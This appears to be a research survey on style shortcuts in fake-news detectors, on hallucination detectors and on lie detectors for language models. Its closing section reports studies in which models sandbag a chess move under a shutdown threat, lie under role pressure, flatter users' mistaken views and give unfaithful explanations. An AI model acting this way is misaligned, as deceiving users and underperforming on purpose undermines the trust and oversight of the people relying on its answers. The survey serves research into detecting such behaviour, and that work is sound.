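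Whether topic or style matters more also varies between collections. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted existing articles and posts so that a feature went with one label in training and with the other in the test. They trained DeBERTa, another relative of BERT, on the sorted material and compared it with the same model trained on an equally large random sample. On GossipCop, reversing the topics lowered accuracy from 88% to 85%, and reversing subjective and neutral style lowered it from 83% to 70%. On Tianchi, another misinformation collection, reversing the topics lowered accuracy from 81% to 35%, while reversing the style did not lower it.

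The largest effect on GossipCop came from perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text's wording is to a language model, rather than from topic or tone. When Wan and colleagues reversed the link between perplexity and the label, accuracy fell from 79% to 26%. A detector can therefore rely on features of wording that a human reader would hardly notice, and rewriting a story from gossip to hard news may not change them.

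Wan and colleagues also had a language model add the styles artificially. They paired formal language with one label and informal language with the other in training, then swapped the pairing in the test. DeBERTa's average accuracy over 16 collections fell from 80% to 7%. Human checkers found that the rewriting had preserved whether a text was true or false in 91% of cases, so changed facts can't account for the fall. The result shows how completely a detector will adopt such a shortcut when one is available. It doesn't measure how much existing detectors depend on formality, because the researchers had built the shortcut into the training data.

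The swap barely changed the accuracy of Llama 3 and Mistral, two language models that had received no training on these collections. Llama 3 fell from 59% to 56%, and Mistral stayed at 54%. Both were already close to guessing before the swap, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

The researchers also asked the language model for versions that sounded as if a young or an old person, or a man or a woman, had written them. The model did this so badly that human judges could barely tell the versions apart, which made this part of the experiment an almost accidental control. DeBERTa's accuracy on these versions fell by only about six points, so rewriting alone had not caused the larger drop in the formality test.

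## Training detectors to ignore style

If every training article appeared in both a sober and a sensational version with the same label, tone would not predict the label, so relying on it would not reduce the training loss. Several research groups have built detectors on this idea.

### SheepDog

Wu and colleagues call their version SheepDog. Before training, GPT-3.5 rewrites each article twice. One rewrite imitates a reliable source (the prompt asks for an "objective and professional" or a "neutral" tone) and the other an unreliable one ("emotionally triggering" or "sensational"). RoBERTa then reads the original x, the reliable version x_r and the unreliable version x_u, and gives each a probability of being fake. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

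L = L_news + L_style + L_reasons

L_news = CE(f(x), y)

L_style = ½ [KL(f(x_r), f(x)) + KL(f(x_u), f(x))]

L_news is the usual cross-entropy for the original article. L_style penalises different predictions for the three versions. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two versions get the same probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. A detector that gave every article a 50% chance of being fake would have an L_style of zero, so L_news is needed to train it to distinguish fake articles from real ones.

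The third loss, L_reasons, trains the detector to predict why an article is fake. GPT-3.5 reads each fake article and picks from four problems: a lack of credible sources, false or misleading information, biased opinion, and inconsistencies with reputable sources. Every real article gets "no" for all four regardless of its content, so these labels largely repeat the real-or-fake label. GPT-3.5 has no sources to consult, so it can judge whether information is false or inconsistent with reputable sources only from its memory and from how the article is written.

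The table compares F1 scores for SheepDog and for plain RoBERTa. The restyled articles are the CNN and *National Enquirer* versions.

| Detector and test | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original articles | 87 | 74 | 82 |
| SheepDog, original articles | 88 | 76 | 93 |
| RoBERTa, restyled articles | 76 | 71 | 52 |
| SheepDog, restyled articles | 81 | 74 | 86 |
| SheepDog without the rewrites, restyled articles | 77 | 71 | 53 |
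| SheepDog without the reasons, restyled articles | 81 | 74 | 85 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the rewrites. Without the reasons, SheepDog loses less than one point on each collection.

The gain of 11 points on LUN's original articles is surprising, because nobody had disguised them. Wu and colleagues explain that LUN's test articles come from publishers absent from the training set, so a detector that relies on publishers' house styles would fail on them. But they also say they split LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both the training and test sets. The rewrites also tripled the number of training texts, which alone may have improved the detector.

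SheepDog's performance also depends on the styles used in training. On restyled LUN articles, it scored about 86 when its unreliable training rewrites were "sensational" and about 77 when they were "emotionally triggering". The sensational rewrites are probably closer to the *National Enquirer* versions in the test, so part of SheepDog's success may come from training on similar text.

### Searching for confusing rewrites

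SheepDog's four tones are fixed in advance, and a detector could learn to handle those four and no others. Park, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, describe AdStyle, which looks for new styles as training goes on. In each of ten rounds, a language model sees earlier rewriting instructions with their scores and proposes 30 new ones. AdStyle tries each instruction on 30 training articles and computes

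score = |0.5 − AUROC|.

A score of zero means the rewriting has reduced the detector to guessing. AdStyle then picks three instructions that push the detector toward guessing, differ from one another and, according to GPT-3.5, preserve the articles' meaning. It rewrites the whole training set with them and trains the detector on the result. One instruction was to use "a nonsensical and absurdly exaggerated tone with a hint of horror", so the rewritten articles may not have kept all their facts.

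The table shows the average AUROC on articles restyled after four publishers. Constraint is a collection of social media posts about COVID-19.

| Training data | Untreated detector | SheepDog | AdStyle |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, 10% of the data | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| PolitiFact, all | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| GossipCop, all | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Constraint, all | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

AdStyle helps most when there is little training data. Its selection step seems to matter less than the search. Choosing three of the proposed instructions at random lowered the AUROC on PolitiFact from 0.94 to 0.93, whereas hiding the earlier scores from the language model lowered it to 0.88. The scores are a rough guide to which instruction most confuses the detector, because with only 30 articles, the AUROC of a guessing detector varies by about 0.1 in either direction by chance.

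### Styles and rewriting models absent from training

SheepDog's robustness doesn't seem to come mainly from learning GPT-3.5's habits, even though GPT-3.5 wrote both its training rewrites and the restyled test articles. When Wu and colleagues used LLaMA2-13B for the training rewrites instead, its score on restyled LUN articles fell from 86 to 82, still far above RoBERTa's 52. Park and colleagues also restyled the PolitiFact test articles with Gemini-Pro, which neither SheepDog nor AdStyle had used in training. AdStyle's AUROC was 0.91 and SheepDog's was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for the detector without either defence.

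Styles that a detector didn't see in training cause more trouble. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, had GPT-4o rewrite both real and fake test articles to express one emotion at a time. SheepDog's F1 score on PolitiFact fell from 89 to 84 for anger, 80 for sadness, 76 for joy and 70 for happiness. It fell 4 to 7 points on LUN and hardly at all on GossipCop. SheepDog was trained on alarming prose but not on cheerful prose, which would explain why anger lowered its PolitiFact score the least. Cheerful rewrites of grim news may also distort the content more, and Guo and colleagues checked only some of the rewrites by hand.

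When Tahmasebi and colleagues rewrote real articles to be negative and fake ones to be positive, SheepDog lost 11 points on PolitiFact, about half of RoBERTa's loss, and 6 on GossipCop. It did much worse when they made all the GossipCop articles neutral, flagging 93% of the real ones as fake. That result seems atypical, because SheepDog's training had included neutral rewrites and other researchers found it stable on GossipCop. The cause may be something peculiar to the test rewrites or to that training run.

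*MANTIS* (2026) retested SheepDog on articles that GPT-5-mini had rewritten under stricter instructions to keep every number, negation and expression of doubt. Each article had three versions, which changed its style, its emotion or how attention-grabbing it was. At least one rewrite reversed SheepDog's verdict on 9% of the GossipCop articles it had first classified correctly, compared with 16% for plain RoBERTa. On PolitiFact, SheepDog had almost no advantage (16% against 17%), and its F1 score on the restyled articles was slightly lower than RoBERTa's (80 against 82). The PolitiFact test has only 90 articles, so a two-point gap means little, but a strong defence should have shown a clear gain.

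*MANTIS* also proposes a defence that makes six rewrites of each training article and, at every step, trains the detector on the original and whichever rewrite currently has the highest loss. This lowered the share of reversed verdicts to 8% on PolitiFact and 5% on GossipCop. Some of the improvement comes from the underlying model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is much larger than RoBERTa. That model scored 89 on the restyled PolitiFact articles when trained only on the originals, 9 points above SheepDog. Adding the highest-loss rewrites raised its score to 91. A stronger model may therefore improve robustness more than training on rewrites does, at least on this small collection.

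### Removing the cue from the text

A second approach is to rewrite every text before it reaches the detector, in training and in use. Wan and colleagues tested this in *Truth over Tricks*. They reversed shortcuts by sorting existing texts or by having a language model rewrite them. They used 14 existing collections of fake news, rumours and disinformation, and built two more by putting wrong answers into factual statements. The seven detectors they tested were two prompted language models, classifiers based on BERT and DeBERTa, and three models designed to resist bias.

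Those three designs offered little protection. Reversing the link between formal language and the label lowered their average accuracy from 77–78% to 9–15%. Even general rewriting prompts that specified no style changed the texts enough to lower DeBERTa's accuracy from 80% to 11%. Wan and colleagues also tested what the detectors had learned instead of truth. After DeBERTa was trained on "real" and "fake" texts that differed in sentiment, its accuracy at telling positive from negative texts rose by up to 27% on two unrelated tests.

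Their remedy, SMF, uses a language model to paraphrase each text, summarise its facts or make it neutral. The table shows DeBERTa's average accuracy over the 16 collections with whichever version worked best.

| Cue reversed in the test | Without SMF | With SMF | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 7% | 53% | Paraphrase |
| Simple or complex words | 6% | 57% | Paraphrase |
| Sentiment | 19% | 45% | Summary |
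| Traces of general rewriting | 11% | 36% | Summary |

The largest relative gain in the study, 838%, is an increase from 7% to 64% for one of the bias-resistant designs. None of DeBERTa's scores comes near the 80% it reached without an added cue. The rewriting could have removed useful information too, but it lowered DeBERTa's scores by only 1 to 5 points in the tests on imitated age and gender, where the cues were too faint to matter much. More probably, part of the cue remained after the rewriting. The test is also harsher than most real collections, where no single cue matches the label so closely. Wan and colleagues also trained only a small network on top of DeBERTa, which limited how far it could adapt.

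*FactGuard* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes more of the style by using a language model to extract an article's events, and reports better accuracy and robustness on two collections. A list of events still contains the article's topic and the names of the people involved.

### What remains when style is gone

A detector that used only an article's topic would reduce SheepDog's style loss, L_style, to zero. Suppose all the training articles about cancer cures are fake and all those about city budgets are real. Rewriting an article doesn't change its topic, so the detector gives all three versions the same verdict. The verdicts are also correct, so L_news is close to zero, and training would not push the detector towards checking claims.

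SheepDog flagged all three versions of the article that recommended cannabis oil as a cancer treatment, and gave "false or misleading information" as its main reason. It may have detected that the claim was false, or it may have learned that articles about cannabis oil and cancer are usually fake. In the second case, it would also flag a correct report that the oil does not cure cancer, but Wu and colleagues did not test it on such a report.

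Topic can be a strong shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined ISOT, the collection whose true articles all come from Reuters. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label had a perfect F1 score, because real and fake articles never shared a label. Text classifiers trained on ISOT did nearly as well on later articles from the same collection, but their AUROC was only 0.54–0.57 on LIAR, a separately built collection. Success on later articles from the same collection is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on other collections. SheepDog's scores on PolitiFact and GossipCop have this limitation, since the test articles are the most recent fifth of each collection.

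Restyling a text also leaves its names in place, and a detector can learn to rely on them. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, found that in a collection from the Chinese platform Weibo, 97% of the 29 items naming Donald Trump in 2010–2017 were real, but only 33% of those in 2018 were. To reduce such effects, they trained a second model that saw only the names, added its score to the detector's during training, and then discarded it, so that the detector would learn what could not be predicted from the names. For BERT, this raised the F1 score on 2018 news from 76 to 77 on Weibo and from 79 to 80 on GossipCop.

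Zhu and colleagues count writing style and emotion among the signals that generalise better than names, so their method stops the detector from using names as a shortcut but deliberately leaves style available as another. When Park and colleagues tested the method on restyled PolitiFact articles, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.85 for the untreated detector, but it did slightly better than that detector on the other two collections.

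Testing a style-trained detector on a new collection removes some of these shortcuts. Tahmasebi and colleagues trained SheepDog on PolitiFact and tested it on LUN, which also covers mostly politics. Its accuracy was 67%, compared with the 93% that Wu and colleagues reported after training on LUN itself. It caught 77% of the fake articles but passed only 57% of the real ones. MANTIS, trained on English celebrity news from GossipCop, was 61% accurate on Chinese news covering nine topics. It scored 58–61% on rewritten versions of the Chinese articles, so style can explain few of its errors. The change of language makes this test especially hard, but the results show that a detector can be almost equally accurate in every style and still be poor at recognising fake news.

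### Changing the facts after training

To find out whether a detector trained to ignore style responds to truth, researchers would have to run the crossed test before and after training, keeping the topic and names constant. Suppose that before training, restyling a text reverses 30% of the detector's verdicts and changing a fact reverses 10%. If training lowers these rates to 5% and 3%, the detector has only become less sensitive to both kinds of change. If training lowers the first rate to 5% and raises the second to 60%, the detector has become better at responding to the facts.

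The evaluations of SheepDog, AdStyle and *MANTIS* all changed the presentation but not the facts. Guo and colleagues list changing both at once as future work. Wan and colleagues have suitable material in their two collections of factual statements, which include false ones such as "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki", but they did not test SheepDog or AdStyle.

Related research suggests that training a detector to ignore style could make it miss small changes in meaning. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. These classifiers are usually made robust by training them on small edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. Chen and colleagues found that this can make them more likely to miss small edits that do change the correct answer. A classifier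 that learns to ignore small differences may also ignore an added "not". SheepDog's style loss similarly rewards giving similar texts the same verdict, but nobody has shown that SheepDog has this problem, and rewriting a whole article is a different kind of change from a small edit.

Chen and colleagues address this by training the classifier on both kinds of edit, so that it learns to ignore harmless changes and respond to the ones that matter. A fake-news detector could be trained the same way, on pairs of articles that differ in one fact and have opposite labels. This could teach it to notice contradictions within an article, or to use what its language model has already learned about cancer treatments, but it would not supply facts the model lacks, such as the day a bridge reopened.

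## Tests of hallucination detectors

A language model's wrong dates usually aren't attempts to mislead, and they read much like its right ones. But a hallucination detector can use evidence that a fake-news classifier lacks. The company that runs the model can ask it the same question again, look at the probability it gave to each word, or read its internal activations. These signals describe the model, not the world, so a detector that uses them may still be responding to something that tends to accompany errors rather than to the errors themselves.

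### Three signals of a likely error

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. The simplest detectors combine these probabilities into a single score, often the perplexity,

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th of N tokens. If the model gave each of an answer's three tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If it gave one of them only 0.2, the perplexity is 1.83, and the detector treats the answer as riskier.

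This score mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may assign nearly all its probability to answers that say the bridge reopened on Tuesday, but split that probability between answers that start with "Tuesday" and answers that start with "It reopened". The split lowers the probability of whichever first token the model picks, even though both answers give the same day.

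Semantic entropy is an attempt to remove the wording. The detector asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and groups the answers by meaning. It then computes

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. (Some versions weight the answers by their probability instead of counting them.) Suppose that of ten answers about the bridge, six mean Tuesday, three mean Wednesday and one means Friday. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. If all ten mean Tuesday, in whatever words, it is zero. It is also zero if all ten mean Tuesday and the bridge reopened on Wednesday.

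The third method is a probe on the model's activations. A common baseline is SAPLMA, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's small neural network trained on true and false statements. It needs only one answer, but it requires access to the model's internals.

### What counted as a hallucination

To score a detector, researchers must first decide which answers are wrong. Many studies did this by measuring how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined the usual measure, ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts have in common and computes an F1 score from its length. Answers that score below 0.3 count as hallucinations.

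Suppose the reference answer is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". One of the model's six words matches, so precision is 1/6 and recall is 1. The F1 score is therefore 0.29, and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "July 16, 1964" and the model writes "July 16, 1946", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the wrong answer counts as correct.

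Three people checked 200 answers by Mistral-7B, a small open model. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE and an LLM judge disagreed. People considered only 40% of the answers that ROUGE labelled as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that the LLM judge labelled as hallucinations. Each method caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. ROUGE's precision is probably higher on ordinary answers, since fewer of them are disputed.

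The researchers then scored six detectors twice, once with labels from ROUGE and once with labels from the judge. AUROC fell most for the perplexity detector on Mistral's answers to questions people had typed into Google, from 0.852 to 0.584. The researchers report this as a drop of 45.9% because they divided the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the starting score, as is usual, gives 31%. The detector's advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5, shrank by about three quarters.

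Other detectors lost less, and some gained. Averaged over three sets of questions, semantic entropy's score fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama-3.1-8B. With the judge's labels, it scored highest of the six detectors for both models. Perplexity's score also rose slightly for Llama, so the collapse did not occur with every model.

Much of the inflation came from answer length. ROUGE gave almost every answer of more than 100 tokens a score below 0.3, whether or not it was correct, so any detector that gave long answers high scores looked good. One such detector was EigenScore, which measures how much the model's activations vary across repeated answers. Its scores correlated with answer length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer without changing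 their factual claims. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC on the Google questions had risen from 0.852 to 0.964.

### Length as a cue

Answer length still helped identify wrong answers even with the judge's labels, because wrong answers tended to be longer. The table shows average AUROCs when the prompt included five examples of the expected kind of answer.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
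|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| EigenScore | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Length of one answer | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Variation in length across ten answers | 0.75 | 0.61 |

*The Illusion of Progress* concludes that length rivals the complex methods. This is fair for Mistral, where the length of a single answer does as well as EigenScore and better than perplexity. For Llama, the conclusion depends on the third length measure, which is arguably a crude version of semantic entropy, because ten answers to the same short question probably say different things if their lengths differ a lot. The length of a single Llama answer, the only one of the three measures an ordinary reader could see, did clearly worse than the better detectors.

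Grover's false answers to questions about CNN articles were longer too. But a guardrail based on length would flag careful, detailed answers and miss short, wrong ones.

Researchers can check whether a detector relies on length by testing it on outputs of similar length. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) did this in *Actionable Hallucination Detection* for models that operate software tools. In one of their examples, a user asks for a flight to Sydney without giving a date, and it counts as a hallucination if the model fills one in. Their detector is a small set of extra weights that runs alongside the model and names the invented value, as in "ungrounded: date".

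With Qwen3-4B, the detector had an AUROC of 0.966. When the researchers divided the outputs into four equal groups by length, it scored between 0.955 and 0.980 in every group. A detector that measured only length would have lost most of its advantage over chance within each group. The AUROC fell to 0.865 for the longest tenth of the outputs, but that group had only 31 cases.

So a good detector does not have to depend on length. However, the task is a groundedness check, which is easier than judging facts. The detector still had to do more than match words, because about half of the invented values appeared somewhere in the conversation. A simple matching rule reached only 0.67.

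Semantic entropy scored 0.64 on the same task because the model tended to invent the same value each time. It also took more than 12 seconds for ten answers in a test where the new detector added 58 milliseconds.

The detector did not depend on length, but one version still did much worse on unfamiliar tools from another collection. The version built on a Llama-based model fell from 0.926 to 0.649, while the Qwen version still scored 0.925.

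### How the detectors compare in 2026

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, giving every detector the same answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, so any bias in its labels affects all the scores. The table shows AUROCs for four kinds of detector, first for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Qwen3-14B.

| Task | Confidence the model states | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | SAPLMA (probe) |
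|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.67 | 0.63 / 0.59 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Working from supplied material | 0.61 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.78 / 0.76 |
| Summarising news | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.67 / 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 / 0.59 | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.51 / 0.62 | 0.83 / 0.77 |

The probe did best in most of these comparisons, but not all. On summaries, the highest score that any of the 16 detectors reached with any of the four main models was 0.70. Using a model's activations did not always help, since several methods that used them did worse than perplexity.

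Semantic entropy did much worse here than in *The Illusion of Progress*. One likely reason is the length of the outputs. If a model writes five summaries of an article, each will probably select slightly different details, so a strict grouping by meaning may put every summary in its own group. Entropy is then at its maximum for good and bad summaries alike. That doesn't explain the weak result on questions, many of which have short answers. Li and colleagues used five repeated answers instead of ten. They also left out refusals, which the earlier study had counted as hallucinations, and included other kinds of question. The published figures aren't enough to determine which of these differences mattered.

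Because disagreements like this are common, *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) treats a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together. Benchmarks differ in what they count as an error, whether they label whole answers, single claims or stretches of text, and where the errors come from. In one illustration, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotators marked characters, words, names or whole sentences.

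The origin of the errors matters most for the question of style. Some benchmarks collect mistakes that models made in ordinary use, while others create them, for example by having a language model write wrong answers on purpose. Belikova and Rykov warn that created data can contain traces of how it was made. *The Illusion of Progress* found that in HaluEval, a popular benchmark of this kind, the hallucinated answers are also longer than the correct ones. The extra length could be typical of hallucinations or, as with the fake hotel reviews, a result of the procedure that produced them.

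OpenHalDet's main comparison uses models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the strongest models of 2026. The stronger models make fewer easy mistakes, so their remaining errors could be harder to detect.

### What probes learn besides truth

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues trained and tested the probes on separate parts of the same dataset, so, as with fake news, a good score may come from a shortcut. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found such a shortcut in RAGTruth, the dataset behind the "supplied material" row in the table above (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*).

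RAGTruth covers question answering, summarisation, and turning structured data into prose (data-to-text). Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text answers, 52% of its answers to questions, and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags every data-to-text answer and no others therefore has an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that compares a model's use of the supplied text with its use of stored knowledge, scored 0.73–0.75, and SAPLMA scored 0.70.

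Within each task, where the rule is useless, the main version of ReDeEP scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on the data task. The overall score was higher than any of these because AUROC compares pairs of answers, and many pairs combined a hallucination from the data task with a correct answer from another task. The detector could rank those pairs correctly just by telling the tasks apart, which is easy because the data task's prompts contain JSON, a data format. A simple probe identified that task with no ranking errors.

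A linear probe had an AUROC of 0.80 overall and 0.64 to 0.69 within each task, so it had learned something besides the task. But what it had learned did not transfer. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55.

The same paper also describes how Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested SAPLMA on negated versions of the kind of statement it was trained on. Its accuracy fell to chance. A probe that had learned to recognise truth should accept "Paris is the capital of France" and reject "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out that SAPLMA might instead have learned a property such as "true and contains no negation", which would fit its training data just as well as truth does.

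They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search, which needs no labels. It looks for a direction in the activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, since exactly one of them is true. But the two also differ in whether they contain the word "not", and the method detected that instead.

### Retraining the probe

When a probe fails on reworded statements, the model's activations may no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, or they may still do so in a way the probe was not trained to detect. Testing an existing probe on new wording cannot show which explanation is correct.

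Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training a new probe for each kind of wording. They took simple statements about cities, animals and other subjects, along with questions and answers from three other collections. They then altered this material by adding typos and stray punctuation, negating the statements, translating them into French and Spanish, or changing the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*. The probe for misspelled statements, for example, was trained on misspelled statements, so it could learn a new pattern if one existed.

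The probes for Llama-3.1-8B had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements. They did worse on the altered ones, despite the retraining. With typos and changes to punctuation or word order, their performance fell further the more unusual the text became, as measured by perplexity. Translation also lowered performance markedly, although it barely raised the perplexity. The decline appeared in all four model families Haller and colleagues tested, though its size varied a lot.

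The new probes handled negation well. The failure that Levinstein and Herrmann found therefore seems to come from the trained probe, and the activations contain the information needed to handle "not". That is fairly encouraging for researchers but less so for a guardrail operator, who has to choose one probe in advance and can't retrain it for every way a model might word a falsehood.

For the other alterations, the results suggest that the problem lies in the activations. Haller and colleagues go further and conclude that the models' knowledge is itself brittle. But they read the activations only at the last token of each statement, and the information could be elsewhere. Their results for model size give some reason to suspect this. A probe on the largest Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, lost accuracy faster than probes on smaller ones. But when the researchers asked the models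 whether each statement was true and measured the probability of "true", the larger models were slightly more robust. Some of the decline may also come from alterations that changed what a statement said, since a typo can turn one name or number into another and machine translation makes mistakes.

Haller and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the exam questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test. The probes' AUROC started higher but fell about as steeply as before.

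A truth probe can be sensitive to style even though it doesn't take the text as input, because a statement's wording affects the model's activations. The probe does best when the wording resembles the text the model usually processes.

### When the model is confidently wrong

An invented birthday is easy to detect with semantic entropy, because the model will give different dates when asked repeatedly. A wrong answer is much harder to detect when a misleading pattern leads the model to repeat it.

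Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such patterns on purpose. They invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, a university, an employer and three other attributes, and trained small language models on texts about them. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, and otherwise the attribute was random. As ρ rose, the models' errors became harder to detect with either methods based on token probabilities or a linear probe. The researchers also trained models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people. Those models refused less often when ρ was high, and models with a billion parameters did no better than models a tenth of that size.

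Even a perfectly calibrated model can fail this way. Suppose 90% of the people with a certain surname were born in the same city, and someone asks a model where ten strangers with that name were born. If the model names that city each time with 90% confidence and is right nine times, its calibration is perfect. But its confidence reflects only how strong the pattern is, so the wrong answer gets the same confidence as the nine right ones, and using confidence to pick it out gives an AUROC of 0.5.

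Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem in a simplified setting, where a model learns to predict one of two labels. In some regions of the input space, 99% of examples have the same label, while in others the labels are random. Given enough data, the model fits every training example and is also almost fully confident about new examples in the patterned regions, so no fixed confidence threshold can separate the examples it has seen from those it hasn't. Wang and colleagues count any confident answer about an unseen example as a failure, although 99% of the answers in those regions would be right. The theorem therefore shows that confidence cannot separate memorized answers from good guesses, which is a narrower claim than that it cannot separate true answers from false ones.

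More direct evidence comes from existing models answering SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The test measured how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Answers that combined closely associated names came with higher stated confidence and were repeated more consistently by the models tested, which included GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. This would be harmless if those answers were also right more often, but for two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, the detectors also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones as the association grew. Most were barely better than guessing in the group with the closest association.

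*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by how a model behaves when the question is rephrased. Some errors disappear under at least one rephrasing, so the model evidently had the knowledge. The paper compares these to a well-known slip in which people who know the ark was Noah's still answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on it. Other errors persist under every rephrasing. In a third group, the model never answers correctly but admits uncertainty on at least one version of the question.

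Seven detectors based on uncertainty gave their highest average scores to the third group. Kim and colleagues regard this as a failure, because they don't count an admission of uncertainty as a hallucination, but their own figures support a more favorable reading. When every version of the prompt only asked for an answer, the third group made up 2% of the errors and persistent errors made up 36%. When some versions added that the model could say "I don't know", the third group grew to 32% and persistent errors shrank to 4%. The detectors saw only the original question and its answer, so most of the answers in the enlarged third group were false statements presented as fact, and the detectors were right to flag them.

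On this reading, uncertainty-based detectors are fairly good at finding errors that the model would flag itself if prompted. Prompting the model this way may then be a simpler safeguard, though it could also lead the model to decline questions it would have answered correctly.

The remaining 4% are persistent errors, which the models kept asserting even when they could say "I don't know". On average, the seven detectors missed half of these, compared with 31% of the errors in the third group, but results varied widely between detectors. Among the uncertainty signals, those from a model's internal states worked best on persistent errors, and confidence expressed in words worked worst. Correcting these errors was harder than detecting them. Methods that used outside information fixed about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, and the others fixed almost none.

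## Tests of lie detectors for language models

A model that lies about when a bridge reopened has learned the correct date and isn't guessing, so it may give the same wrong date every time someone asks. Measures of uncertainty that expose many hallucinations could then miss the lie. A lie detector has to identify what the model believes, so testing one requires examples in which that belief is known.

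### How researchers establish that a model lied

Hopkins and colleagues use the usual method, which is to compare a model's neutral answer with its answer under pressure. In one of their tests, a model in the role of a strong chess player finds the move that leads to checkmate. The researchers then tell it that it will be shut down and its weights deleted if its rating is above 1,200, and it picks a worse move in the same position. When they ask it to reconsider, it gives the same move again.

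Hopkins and colleagues built 12 settings in which models lie and collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models. The table shows four of the main kinds of lie.

| Kind of lie | What the researchers did | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Factual lie | Gave it a role with a reason to hide a fact | Contradicted its own neutral answer |
| Sandbagging | Gave it a reason to seem less able | Performed worse than it could |
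| Unfaithful explanation | Put a star next to a wrong answer, after examples in which the starred answers were right | Chose the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star |
| Sycophancy | Had the user express a mistaken view | Agreed, against its own neutral answer |

A model can change its answer without lying. If it is unsure, almost any change to the prompt may change its answer. Hopkins and colleagues noticed that a user's opinion sometimes moved answers towards that opinion and sometimes away from it, apparently at random, but their original labels counted every move towards it as sycophancy. This is one reason they had GPT-5 check the labels. In one group of settings, which tested whether models favour text presented as their own, the check changed 46% of the labels.

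GPT-5's labels are also uncertain. On small samples, they matched a human annotator's for all ten cases of sycophancy, but for only seven of ten unfaithful explanations and six of ten games.

### When a contradiction is not a lie

Smith and colleagues raise a problem that better checking of individual labels would not solve. They want detectors to catch strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something, but they argue that many supposed examples may be simpler. A stick insect fools predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. The owner could test this by acting sceptical and watching whether the dog changes its tactics.

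Some researchers have trained models to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. These answers are probably more like a reflex than a planned lie. Reflexive and planned falsehoods may have little in common inside a model, so a detector could catch one kind and miss the other, and the results of a test that mixes them would be hard to interpret.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is lying. MASK, a set of scenarios that Hopkins and colleagues also used, casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that the documents were secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. A model playing a character may not be trying to deceive anyone, just as an actor on stage isn't. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written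 such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning engineers, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. The question itself may have prompted these answers, so they don't prove that Gemini treated the scenario as fiction while responding to it.

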